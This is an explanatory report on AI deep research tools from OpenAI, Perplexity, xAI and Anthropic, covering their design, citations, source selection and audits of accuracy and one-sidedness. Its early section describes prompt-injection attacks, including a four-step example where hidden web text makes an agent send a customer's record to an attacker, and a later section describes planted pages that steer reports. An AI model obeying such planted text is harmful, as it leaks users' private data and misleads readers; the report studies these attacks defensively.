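The malicious pages and hidden text that Google warns developers about are forms of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in what the model reads. According to the system card, such an attack might make the tool give a wrong answer, such as recommending the attacker's product, or leak private information from the conversation. OpenAI trained the model to resist these instructions. It also prevented the model from visiting web addresses it had made up, because an address can carry stolen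 data to whoever runs the website.

OpenAI tried five attacks, each with and without these protections. Text-only attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 4% of attempts without the protections. With them, four of the attacks never worked and the fifth worked once in 197 attempts. A smaller set of multimodal attacks, which involve material other than text, succeeded in up to 18.5% of attempts without the protections. With them, the most effective attack succeeded once in 38 attempts and the rest never did.

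These are good results on a narrow test. All five attacks tried to make the tool do something conspicuous, such as answering "hacked", naming a random place or advertising a website. The test didn't cover attacks that only nudge the model towards certain sources. OpenAI expects some real attacks to be more advanced than its examples and acknowledges some risk remains.

The system card also covers privacy. A user could ask deep research to build a profile of someone from details scattered across a dozen websites, such as their address, hobbies and relatives. OpenAI added a blocklist and trained the model to refuse such requests. On 55 handwritten test cases, the released version scored 0.96 out of 1 for following the company's rules on personal data, compared with 0.69 for a version that OpenAI calls "rails free".

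Connected apps raise the stakes, because they let the tool search private documents as well as the web. As a safeguard, deep research in ChatGPT can read from connected apps but can't write to them. It can't send an email or change a file, for example. However, OpenAI's developer guide *Deep Research* includes an example in which an agent leaks data without writing to any app:

1. The agent reads a customer's record in a company database.
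2. It searches the web for background on the customer's employer.
3. It opens a page with hidden text telling it to include the customer's record in its next search.
4. It runs that search, and the customer's name and email address go to the attacker.

The guide recommends logging and reviewing tool calls, or doing the research in two stages, with web access in the first and private data in the second. Yet OpenAI doesn't let developers require a person's approval for each request that a research model makes to a connected data source. It reasons that these requests only read data, so reviewing them adds less value. In the example, though, the damage comes from a search that a careful reviewer could have stopped before it ran.

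### From reports to other kinds of work

When OpenAI launched deep research, it said that the tool would eventually investigate questions while another agent, Operator, acted on the results. On 17 July 2025 it combined the two in ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the new agent could write research reports, operate websites through a visual browser, run code and produce slides and spreadsheets. Users who wanted more extensive research could switch to agent mode, and the original deep research tool stayed in the menu.

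In September 2026 OpenAI brought deep research to Codex, its coding tool, and to ChatGPT Work, which takes on longer office tasks. According to the 9 September entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, users can steer the research as it runs and receive the findings as an editable document with citations, a presentation, a spreadsheet or a website. The entry was gone from the notes by the end of October, so it is unclear whether this version is still available.

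ChatGPT Work can also use one piece of work as the basis for the next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* gives the example of turning customer research into a campaign brief, and then into marketing material for several countries. A mistaken figure in the research could end up in an advertisement several steps away from its citation. Editing can also introduce errors. If someone shortens "rose among the lowest-attaining pupils" to "rose" and leaves the link in place, the citation no longer supports the sentence, and the activity record of the research run won't show the edit.

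## Other designs from Perplexity, xAI and Anthropic

Perplexity and xAI released rival tools within about two weeks of OpenAI's launch and competed on speed. Anthropic followed in April 2025 with a design that split the research among several agents working in parallel. Another agent added the citations after the report was complete, so even an accurate citation can reveal little about how the model arrived at the claim.

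### Perplexity Deep Research

Perplexity, which runs the AI search engine of the same name, launched its version of Deep Research on 14 February and said each run performed dozens of searches and read hundreds of sources (Perplexity, 2025). The tool was free on the web, with a daily limit for people without a subscription. Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025) reproduced a post in which the company set that limit at five runs and gave Pro subscribers 500 a day, although its announcement had promised them unlimited runs. OpenAI's tool still required its $200 plan.

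Perplexity advertised runs of 2 to 4 minutes. In *Thoughts on Perplexity Deep Research, after 24 hours of heavy use* (2025), a blogger found that they often took 5 to 20 minutes, and wondered whether demand had slowed the tool down or Perplexity wanted it to appear to do as much work as its rivals. The blogger could follow the model's reasoning during a run but could no longer see it after leaving the page, and Perplexity hid it once the answer was ready. Users who left a run unattended therefore had a harder time finding out how the tool had worked.

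Perplexity has since redesigned the tool. According to its *What's new in advanced deep research*, the tool now asks clarifying questions before starting on a broad topic, lets users add follow-up questions during the run, and shows its progress through the sources. That display could cover far more sources than the citations do. The United Nations University, which lists Perplexity's tool among several deep research tools, describes a test in which one such tool scanned 120 websites and cited eight.

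According to the same help page, Perplexity uses Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for subscribers to Max, its top plan. The page is undated, so the model may have changed. In this arrangement, Perplexity decides how much users see of the work done by another company's model.

### xAI DeepSearch

Elon Musk's company xAI demonstrated DeepSearch and its Grok 3 model in a livestream on 17 February 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). Users needed either Premium+, a paid tier of the social network X, or a separate SuperGrok subscription. According to ETCentric's *xAI Launches Grok 3 as Standalone and for X Premium+ Subs* (2025), xAI promised results "within seconds".

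DeepSearch searched posts on X as well as the web and returned a concise summary, according to MSPoweruser's *Grok 3's DeepSearch scans X (formerly Twitter)'s feed*. Its speed and short summaries made it closer to a quick chatbot search than to OpenAI's half-hour reports. DeepSearch also showed users how it interpreted their question and planned to respond, according to MediaPost's *Elon Musk's xAI Releases Grok 3, 'DeepSearch'*. If it misinterpreted the question, they could ask again without losing much time.

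Because DeepSearch uses posts from X as sources, a report can accurately cite a head teacher's post that results went up after a phone ban without having any data on results, and the head teacher can later delete the post. These details date from the launch, and xAI may have changed or replaced DeepSearch since.

### Claude Research

Anthropic launched Research, a feature of its assistant Claude, on 15 April 2025. Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) describes it as an early beta for Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers in the United States, Japan and Brazil. The feature could search a user's email, calendar and Google documents as well as the web. On 1 May, Anthropic added a more thorough mode that could also search other connected apps. Its announcement, *Claude can now connect to your world*, estimated that most reports would take 5 to 15 minutes and some up to 45.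 Pro subscribers got access on 3 June.

Claude's Research feature is now available on all paid plans, in a browser and in the desktop and mobile apps, according to Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*. The user turns it on from a menu and asks a question. Claude doesn't always start a run, and a user who doesn't notice could mistake an ordinary chat answer for a researched one. When no run starts, Anthropic suggests telling Claude to use the research tool. Claude may also ignore connected documents until the user mentions them.

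Another Anthropic help page, *When should I use web search, extended thinking, and Research?*, gives a much shorter time for a run, one to three minutes, with five or more tool calls. It doesn't explain the difference. It also recommends ordinary web search to people who want to steer Claude more, which suggests that Research gives them less control.

### Who sees what in Anthropic's system

In June 2025 Anthropic published an engineering account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, and example prompts, the written instructions for each agent. The blogger ArthurChiao (2025) reprinted the prompts in English with a Chinese translation of the account, *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的*. These documents describe what each agent receives and passes on, though Anthropic may have changed the system since then.

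Only the lead agent works directly from the user's question. It decides whether to examine one issue from several angles, split the question into independent parts, or treat it as a simple lookup. Then it writes a plan. Google's tool shows the user its plan for approval, but Anthropic instructs the lead agent in its prompt not to ask the user anything and to start the subagents as soon as the plan is ready.

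For most questions the lead agent creates three subagents, and the prompt sets a maximum of 20. Each one gets a task description with an objective, a format for its findings, suggested sources and the limits of its topic. This description is the subagent's only information about the user's question. If the school governor asks whether phone bans improve results, and the lead agent turns this into "find evidence that phone bans improve results", a subagent could follow its instructions exactly and never look for studies that found no effect.

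Anthropic ran into a similar problem with short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Its engineers then had the lead agent write more detailed task descriptions.

Each subagent then searches on its own. Its prompt recommends queries of fewer than five words and tells it to open promising pages instead of relying on search-result extracts. It can make up to 20 tool calls and consult about 100 sources before the system shuts it down. It is also instructed to flag speculation, marketing language and conflicts it can't resolve.

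The subagent returns a condensed report to the lead agent, and most of the detail is lost in this step. Suppose the national evaluation of phone bans covered only schools that had volunteered. The subagent might leave this out because its task was to find the effect on results. Nothing would alert the lead agent to the omission, since it normally works from the subagents' reports and not from the pages themselves.

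The account presents this condensing as a benefit, since "the essence of search is compression". Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, gives an example from outside research, in which a subagent reads a customer's full order history and passes on only 50 to 100 tokens. Anthropic recommends this approach when the criteria for what to extract are clear, as they are for an order number. They can be less clear in research, where a detail may become important only when another subagent finds something that contradicts it.

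The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to send out more subagents. When findings conflict, it has instructions in its prompt to consider how recent they are and how well they fit the other facts, and otherwise to use its judgment. In the governor's case, the large study that found no effect would seem to fit poorly with the three that agreed, although it might be the most reliable of the four.

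Anthropic compares the loss of information between agents to a "game of telephone". It suggests that subagents save their work in files and give the lead agent a reference to each file instead of retelling the contents. It recommends this especially for code, reports and charts, but doesn't say whether Research uses this method.

### Adding the citations afterwards

The lead agent writes the report without citations, because its prompt forbids them. The finished text and the source documents then go to a citation agent. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the documents are complete pages or only the parts the subagents kept.

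The citation agent can add a citation only where a document directly supports the text. It can't change anything else, not even a space. The system removes the citations from the agent's output, compares the rest with the original report, and rejects the output if the two differ.

This gives the report a partial second check, since the citation agent compares each claim with the documents rather than a subagent's summary. If the governor's report states that bans raised results in schools generally, the citation agent might notice that the evaluation covered only volunteers and decline to cite the evaluation. But it can't correct the sentence or send it back, so the governor would still receive the claim without a link.

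A missing citation isn't much of a warning, though, because a reader can't tell whether the sentence is common knowledge or no document supported it. According to the same prompt, not every statement needs a citation, and the citation agent should concentrate on key facts and claims that readers would want to verify.

Even an accurate citation may point to a page the claim didn't come from. The citation agent looks for a document that supports the sentence, and its prompt doesn't tell it to find the one the sentence was based on. In the phone-ban run, one subagent might take a finding from a newspaper story while another opens the official evaluation to look up the number of schools. The lead agent includes the finding, and the citation agent links it to the evaluation. The governor gets a better source than the one the subagent used, but won't learn that the finding came from a newspaper,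 which matters if the subagent took other findings from the same story.

A claim could also come from the lead agent's training instead of a web page. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to begin with its "existing knowledge and reasoning" on steps that it can't divide among subagents. It might write from its training that France restricted phones in schools, and leave the citation agent to find a page that supports this.

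In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic told users that citations would let them know "exactly where each insight originated". Under this design, a citation can identify a page that supports the claim, which is what most readers need to check it. Tracing the claim's origin would require a record of which subagent opened the page, what it reported and how the lead agent used that report.

Anthropic also sells developers a different method, in which the model adds citations as it writes, choosing from source text that the system has split into sentences. In Anthropic's announcement, the head of Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, said problems with invented sources and formatting had fallen from 10% to 0%. This is a customer's testimonial with no description of the test. The method connects citations more closely to the writing, but a model can still cite text that wasn't the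 basis for its sentence.

### Gains, costs and failures

On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, so it could mean a rise from about 10 points to 19 or from about 40 to 76.

The team of agents did especially well on questions that can be split into separate parts. Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The subagents divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Parallel searching also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Anthropic's account persuaded Willison, who had doubted that using several agents was worth the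 complexity.

Much of the improvement may come from using more tokens. Anthropic found that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts that Google also used, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic doesn't say how a single agent would have done with as many tokens as the multi-agent system, so it's unclear how much of the 90.2% improvement came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens.

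The engineers began testing with about 20 questions based on real use. They argued that a small set is enough early on, when one change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. Later they used a model as a judge to score hundreds of reports from 0 to 1 and give each a pass or fail. The criteria were whether claims matched their sources, citations were accurate, the report covered everything the user asked for, the sources were good, and the agents used their tools sensibly. They tried a separate judge for each criterion, but found that a single judge gave more consistent scores that better matched people's judgments.

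Human testers found problems that the automated tests had missed. Early versions consistently chose content farms (websites that mass-produce articles to rank highly in search results) over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic says that adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped. Testers also found that the system made up answers to unusual questions. Other early failures were more obvious, such as creating 50 subagents for a simple question or searching endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

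Users also complained that the agents were "not finding obvious information". At first the engineers who built the system couldn't tell whether the agents had written bad queries, picked poor sources or run into a broken tool. They could diagnose the failures only after adding full tracing, a detailed log of what the agents did.

### What users can see and change

Users of Research may not get that record. In its help pages, Anthropic promises citations but doesn't mention a plan to approve, a live list of sources or a way to redirect a run. Turning on Research also turns on extended thinking, in which Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Anthropic doesn't specify how much of the agents' reasoning users can see or whether it stays with the report.

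The 2025 design would have made it difficult to redirect a run in any case. The lead agent had to wait for each group of subagents to finish and couldn't give them new instructions while they worked, and the subagents couldn't coordinate with one another. If the governor had wanted to switch from primary to secondary schools halfway through, the lead agent couldn't have told the subagents that were already searching.

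| | Plan approval | Live view | Interruption | Record kept for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | Unknown; asks clarifying questions on broad topics | Yes, a progress display of sources | In part: users can add follow-up questions during a run | Unknown; in February 2025 the reasoning was hidden after the run |
| xAI DeepSearch (at launch) | Unknown | In part: how it understood the question and planned to respond | Unknown | Unknown |
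| Claude Research | Not in the 2025 design; unknown today | Unknown | Unknown | Citations in the report; otherwise unknown |

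## A smartphone table from OpenAI's launch and the choice of sources

OpenAI promised that deep research would produce reports "at the level of a research analyst", and its launch page included a sample table of smartphone adoption by country. The table put iOS, the iPhone operating system, at 69% in Japan and Google's Android at 31%, citing the websites Statcounter and Statista. The technology analyst Benedict Evans checked the Japanese figures for *The Deep Research problem*, published in February 2025.

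### Tracing one number

Evans asked whether the two websites gave those figures, and then whether the figures were right. Statcounter had not put iOS at 69% for more than a year. After getting past several hurdles on Statista, Evans found that its data came from the research firm Kantar and were nearly the reverse of OpenAI's. A Japanese regulator's report gave a third set of figures, with Android slightly ahead.

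| Origin of the figures | What they measure | iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample table | "Adoption", which could mean several things | 69% | 31% |
| Kantar, republished by Statista | Phones that consumers bought over three months | 36% | 63% |
| The Japanese regulator's report | Phones in use | 47% | 53% |

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Statcounter measures web traffic with tracking code on more than a million websites and counts page views, not visitors. In its example, a person loads one page in one browser and 500 in another, so the first browser gets less than 1% of that person's usage and the second more than 99%. A phone whose owner browses all day therefore counts for much more than one whose owner mainly makes calls.

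This can turn a minority of phones into a large majority of traffic. Suppose that 47 of every 100 phones in Japan are iPhones, as in the regulator's report, and that the average iPhone loads two and a half times as many pages as the average Android phone (an invented ratio). The iPhone's share of page views is then:

47 × 2.5 / (47 × 2.5 + 53) = 117.5 / 170.5 ≈ 69%

DeviceAtlas' *5 facts about mobile landscape Japan* gives another traffic count close to OpenAI's figures, with iOS at 68.3% and Android at 31.2% in the first quarter of 2018. There is no evidence that the model used that page, but OpenAI's 69% looks much more like a share of traffic than a share of phones. It may have been an old Statcounter figure.

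Kantar's panel measures sales. According to a note on Worldpanel's *Android vs. iOS*, the figures cover three months at a time and leave out phones bought by businesses. Evans was puzzled that they moved by up to 20 percentage points from month to month. That would be very strange for phones in use, since most people keep a phone for years, but sales can change much faster, for instance when a new iPhone comes out. iOS was the top system in Japan in the last quarter of 2024, according to Worldpanel's commentary, so the same panel could support opposite claims about which system leads, depending on the quarter.

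Statista mostly republishes other organisations' data, and Evans compared citing it to citing "a Google search result". Statista's *Monthly market share of operating systems in Japan 2023-2024* (2024) uses page views and covers desktop computers and tablets as well as phones. Readers have to register to see details of its source. A credit to Statista could therefore refer to Kantar's sales figures, web traffic or something else.

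The regulator's figures best match what adoption usually means. Wolters Kluwer's *Japan FTC Published Report on Mobile OS and App Distribution Sector Inquiry* gives them as 53.4% for Android and 46.6% for iOS. Evans described them as the regulator's own survey results. But in the Japan Fair Trade Commission's summary of the report, *モバイルOS等実態調査報告書（概要）* (2023), the chart of phones in use comes from a research institute at the mobile operator NTT Docomo, which published the data in 2022. Even a careful expert like Evans had therefore named the publisher of the figures instead of their source, and the figures were already more than two years old when OpenAI launched its tool.

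The same slide has a second chart with Statcounter's figures. The regulator notes beneath it that these shares differ from shares of phones in use because page views vary between devices. The document was published two years before the launch, and a model that opened it would have found both measures and a warning not to confuse them.

### A correct citation for the wrong measure

According to Evans, the figures in OpenAI's table didn't match the websites it credited, and those websites were poor sources for the question. Even if the figures had matched, the table would still have relied on poor sources.

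Suppose the model had copied Statcounter's current figure for Japan exactly and given a working link to the page that shows it. A company deciding whether to write its app for Android or iPhones first could still draw the wrong conclusion, because it wants to know how many people carry each kind of phone. The same figure might suit a company selling advertisements on web pages.

The model also had to interpret a vague question. Evans pointed out that "adoption" could mean phones sold, phones in use, share of use or even share of spending on apps. A human analyst might ask the client which one they meant, or at least label the column. Readers who saw only the word "adoption" could assume whichever meaning suited them.

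Evans concluded more broadly that if a table contains mistakes and readers don't know where, they have to check every number and might as well have done the work themselves. Improving the tool from 85% right to 91% right therefore wouldn't help. Only a tool that was always right would be a different kind of product, and Evans didn't know whether that was possible.

The argument works well at those error rates but is too strong as a general rule. If a table has 40 figures, each with an independent 91% chance of being right, the chance that the whole table is right is 0.91⁴⁰, or about 2%. At 98% per figure it is about 45%, and at 99.9% it is about 96%, which many people would accept for a rough market estimate. Most of the benefit comes when accuracy per figure is already high, but before it is perfect.

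The calculation treats errors as independent, but a bad choice of source affects many figures at once. If a model copied all 40 figures correctly from Statcounter, it would make no copying errors, but every row would measure something other than what the user asked for. Checking a few cells against the source would not reveal the problem.

Evans still thought that someone who already knows a subject could use the tool to draft a 20-page report in a couple of hours instead of a couple of days, and fix the mistakes. But noticing that 69% was suspicious took that kind of knowledge, and people often ask for a research report because they don't know the subject.

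### Other early tests by experts

Adam Kucharski's *The shallowness of Deep Research* describes a test from the week OpenAI opened the tool to Plus subscribers. Kucharski, who studies infectious diseases, asked the tool for a data file of published measurements of antibodies against XBB.1.5, a covid variant, in people who had received an mRNA vaccine. The file was to include every measurement, the time since vaccination, and the person's age and infection history where available. When the tool asked which measure of antibody strength to extract, Kucharski told it to use its scientific judgement.

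The resulting table was disappointing. It left out hundreds of relevant measurements from the dataset of a paper Kucharski's own group had published the year before, an obvious starting point. Kucharski considered the tool's long summary acceptable as an overview of a few papers but not rigorous enough for research. This was only one run, and getting raw data out of the files behind a paper is harder than summarising its text. Still, Kucharski noticed the omission only because the missing data were familiar.

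Other experts were much happier. Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* collected the opinions of 19 readers, including an antitrust lawyer, a mechanical engineer and a medical researcher. Seven rated the tool's response at or near the level of an experienced professional in their field, and most estimated that a person would need at least 10 hours to produce something comparable. These ratings are good evidence that the reports were useful but weaker evidence about source selection, because an expert can be impressed by a report without tracing a figure to its origin, as Evans did, or comparing it with a dataset they already have.

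Commentators at the time commonly attributed poor source selection to paywalls or web search. Braun (2025), in *Deep Research Tools from OpenAI & Google*, argued that the tools could not replace a scientific literature review because most of the literature was behind paywalls. Interconnects' *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science* attributed the problem to web search, which tended to return low-quality pages designed to rank highly. It also noted that the tool couldn't read charts, and predicted that developers would solve all of these problems.

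Some of this has changed. OpenAI has moved the tool to newer models, and since February 2026 users have been able to connect it to other apps and data services, which can include subscription databases they have access to. John Q's *Is Deep Research deep?* (2025) describes using the tool for a book on falling birth rates and asking it for DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles, to guard against invented references. A DOI helps to show that an article exists, but not that it was the right one to rely on.

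Newer models may also be better at detecting mismatched measures. In the 2026 test of social media use described earlier, ChatGPT included a note that its sources used different age groups from the question, and the smartphone table needed a similar note.

The measures still differ. Voronoi (2026), a data graphics site, uses Statcounter data to put Apple at 31.95% of the world's phone web use in May 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global smartphone OS market share* puts iOS at 20% of global sales in the second quarter. MacTech's *Apple remains the leader in terms of smartphone market share in Japan* (2026) cites Counterpoint data giving the iPhone 61% of the Japanese market in February 2026. Someone who checked OpenAI's old table against that last figure might conclude that 69% had been nearly right.

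### An audit of one-sided answers

Evans and Kucharski each examined one piece of work, while *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited thousands of answers. The team, most of whom worked at the software company Salesforce, put 303 questions to nine AI search and deep research products and collected the results as of 27 August 2025.

Of these questions, 168 were on contested subjects from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. The team worded them to lean one way, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

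A program split each answer into statements, and a model judge classified the statements in the debate answers as for, against or neutral towards the position in the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side. The judge also scored the confidence of the answer's tone from 1 to 5. A one-sided answer that scored 5 counted as overconfident.

The researchers also built a grid for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source, and had the judge decide which sources supported which statements. They then used the grid to find the smallest set of sources that supported every statement the full list did, so the remaining sources were redundant.

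| | One-sided debate answers | Overconfident debate answers | Statements per answer | Sources listed per answer | Share of listed sources needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 141.6 | 18.3 | 87.5% |
| You.com, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 52.7 | 57.2 | 63.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30.1 | 7.7 | 5.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 23.9 | 33.2 | 33.1% |
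| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 36.7 | 3.6 | 31.2% |
| GPT-5, ordinary web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 34.9 | 13.5 | 32.8% |

More than half of the debate answers were one-sided in every deep research mode. A single opposing statement was enough to avoid that label, which should have been easy, especially for GPT-5's deep research, with about 142 statements per answer. It was one-sided less often than GPT-5's ordinary search, but some of the improvement may come from writing four times as much.

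About 95% of Copilot's debate answers were one-sided, but none counted as overconfident because the judge never gave a one-sided answer the top score for confidence. A reader who took careful wording as a sign of balance would almost always have been wrong.

The researchers also asked GPT-5's deep research why bottled water should be banned and, separately, why it should not. Each report mostly argued the side the question took. The report against a ban cited evidence that bottled water has the lowest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and a university where plastic waste rose by 8.5% after a ban, as students switched to other bottled drinks. Both findings could be accurate and still give a distorted picture, because the question's wording influenced which evidence the report included.

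A defender of these tools could reply that they did what the user asked. Someone who asks for reasons to ban bottled water may be preparing for a debate and want only those. The audit can't distinguish that person from someone trying to decide. It also didn't test whether the answers were correct, and on some questions the evidence does favour one side. A user who wants a balanced report can reduce the problem by asking a neutral question, or by asking for each side's case separately and comparing the sources.

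The numbers need some caution. The judge's confidence scores had a correlation of 0.72 with people's scores on 100 answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.62 for judgments of whether a source supported a statement, and the researchers relied on about 80,000 of those judgments. They also left out roughly 15% of the web addresses because their program couldn't read the pages. Gemini's average of 24 statements is surprisingly low for a tool whose reports run to thousands of words, so the program may have missed parts of the reports, possibly including opposing arguments.

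Perplexity's results were extreme in another way, with 97.5% of relevant statements unsupported by any listed source. Another benchmark ranked Perplexity's tool first, but a team at Perplexity and a Harvard Business School professor created that benchmark, according to the school's AI Institute. The ranking evidently depends a great deal on who designs the test and what they measure, so it is less informative than the high rate of one-sidedness across all the products.

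### Pages written for AI to cite

Statcounter and Statista weren't trying to mislead anyone. Other publishers have a motive to get their claims into AI reports, and some write pages for that purpose. This is called generative engine optimisation, the successor to search engine optimisation, which aims to place a page near the top of the search results. Much of the newer practice is ordinary marketing. The company selling phone lockers could publish a well-organised page on the benefits of phone bans, and a tool researching the school governor's question might find and cite it.

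*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of attacks, defences and related tests. It argues that the main benefit of a deep research tool, reading many pages that the user never would, is also its weakness. Anyone who can get content into the tool's search results may be able to influence the report. Most systems rely on the model to judge whether a page is credible, and a page it reads early can affect which pages it finds later.

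The team also carried out 3,520 research runs in a closed test environment with planted pages. Their most effective approach made the promoted product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Unlike the prompt injection attacks that OpenAI tested, the planted pages contained no instructions to the model, so defences that look for hidden instructions did not stop them. The pages only made false claims, and the tool has to read claims on web pages to do its research.

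None of the 34 studies tested planted content from start to finish on a commercial product. Companies may have defences that the test environment lacked, and a planted page on the open web has to compete with many others. The experiment shows that the weakness exists, but it is unknown how often manipulation succeeds in Gemini or ChatGPT.

When a planted claim gets through, the citation makes it look more trustworthy. In a list of search results, the governor would see the locker company's name and probably discount its claims about lockers. In a report, the company's claim can appear in the same prose as the findings of a national evaluation, with the same style of link. The accurate citations around a false claim also give readers a reason to trust it. Luo and colleagues warn that a false finding can sit among dozens of correct citations, where readers are less likely to notice it.

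Clicking the link may not help either, because the company's page does contain the claim. The governor has to ask who published the page, how they know, and what they gain if people believe it.

Several links aren't necessarily better than one. If three websites repeat the locker company's figure, a report that cites all three can appear to have independent confirmation. The same thing happens without manipulation when websites republish Kantar's data. Luo and colleagues make the general point that agreement between sources on the open web doesn't make a claim true, and a model that counts matching pages can miss their common origin.

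### What a list of trusted sites leaves unsolved

Users can address much of this by using the ChatGPT control described earlier to restrict a run to websites they trust. This helps guard against content farms and unknown sellers.

But the user has to know which sites to trust before the run starts. Statcounter and Statista are well known, and many people would list them for market research. OpenAI describes the control as a way to focus on "industry-standard sources", and Statcounter is arguably one. A run restricted to those two sites could still reproduce the smartphone table with the same confusion between page views, sales and phones in use.

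A good website can also contain unreliable material. Some respected sites publish comments and articles from outside contributors, and official sites keep old documents online for years. A list of sites doesn't make a report balanced either. A user could fill both bottled-water reports with respectable sources, and someone who already favours a ban might choose sites that make their report more one-sided.

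For the smartphone table, a more precise question would probably help more than a list. The user could ask for the percentage of smartphones in use, along with who collected each figure, how and when. The tool could leave a cell blank if a country had no such figure. This wouldn't prevent every error, but a reader could quickly see if one row contained page views and the next contained sales.

The two controls can also conflict. A user who restricted the Japanese question to government websites might well get the regulator's report, with the right measure and a note about page views. But the figures would date from 2022, and the restriction would exclude any newer survey on a research firm's website.

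## A 2026 test of whether cited pages support the claims

Researchers can check thousands of citations to see whether each cited page supports the claim. This is a narrower question than whether the source is a good one, which takes judgement and which experts can disagree about. Onweller and colleagues at PwC, a consulting and accounting firm, published a test of 14 language models in May 2026. With the 11 leading models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% led to a page on the topic of the claim. But the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

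A test a year earlier put the figure for commercial deep research tools at 78% to 90%. The tools probably didn't get that much worse. The two tests covered different systems and used different definitions of a citation and a failure.

### From a report to a score

The PwC team took 130 questions from two existing sets. One was BrowseComp, the collection of hard-to-find facts that Google and Anthropic also used. The other was a set of 100 research tasks that Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) published in *DeepResearch Bench*. The team built a research agent with web search and ran it with each model in turn. Its instructions set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. The scoring then went as follows:

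1. A parser, an ordinary program that works out the structure of a text, splits the report into sentences and finds the citations. It follows fixed rules, so it gives the same result every time.
2. The parser pairs each sentence with its citations. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser also pairs it with all the preceding sentences in the passage that have no citation.
3. Another program opens each cited address and extracts the text. The link fails if the program gets an error, waits too long or runs into a block.
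4. A model judge reads the sentence and up to 5,000 characters of the page, and decides whether they are on the same topic.
5. A model judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. It gives a 1 if the page supports the sentence or is consistent with it. It gives a 0 if the page contradicts the sentence or lacks the information, or if the judge is uncertain.

The third step catches invented addresses, which Rao and colleagues found made up 3% to 13% of the addresses that models cited. The fifth is the hardest to pass, as these results for nine of the models show:

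| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
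| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 had only one failed link in 2,159 checks, and nearly all its citations led to relevant pages. Someone who clicked on a few would probably be reassured, but fewer than half of the citations passed the support check.

Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet improved from 52% in version 4.5 to 59% in version 4.6. Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, came second overall.

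Onweller and colleagues see a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy. OpenAI's models always produced a cited report and cited the most. Anthropic's sometimes failed to produce one, but had the two highest support scores. The pattern has exceptions, since GPT-5.2 had a higher support score than both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5. The companies' models also differ in many ways besides how much they cite.

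The three open models, which anyone can download, often failed to produce a cited report. Pixtral Large scored higher than GPT-5.4 on support, but its score covers only the one-sixth of questions where it cited something.

Each model may also have answered fewer than 130 questions. Every success rate matches a whole number out of 30. For example, 25 out of 30 is 83.3% and 5 out of 30 is 16.7%, but no whole number out of 130 gives either figure. Each model therefore probably answered 30 questions, or a multiple of 30.

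### What counts as a failure

The parser's rule about preceding sentences can change a score a great deal. Suppose the school governor's report on phone bans has this paragraph, with a single link to the national evaluation at the end:

> Many head teachers believe that phones distract pupils, and several countries have restricted phones. The education ministry evaluated its own ban. Maths results rose among the lowest-attaining pupils.

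The parser pairs all four sentences with the linked evaluation. If the evaluation covers only the ministry's ban, the first two sentences fail and the paragraph scores 50%. A reader who thought the link was meant to support only the last sentence would score the paragraph 100%.

The rule makes sense because models often use one link for a whole paragraph, and if the linked page doesn't support the earlier sentences, those sentences have no source. But the test doesn't distinguish missing citations from misleading ones.

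It also counts contradiction, missing information and uncertainty as the same kind of failure. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% therefore doesn't mean that 52.3% of its claims were false, since a true sentence fails if it has the wrong link. The rule can also be too lenient. It passes false sentences copied accurately from a bad website, and a judge could pass a sentence that is merely consistent with the page.

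A sentence that combines sources, like the one giving the total cost in Google's scuba example, can also fail, because the judge compares it with one page at a time.

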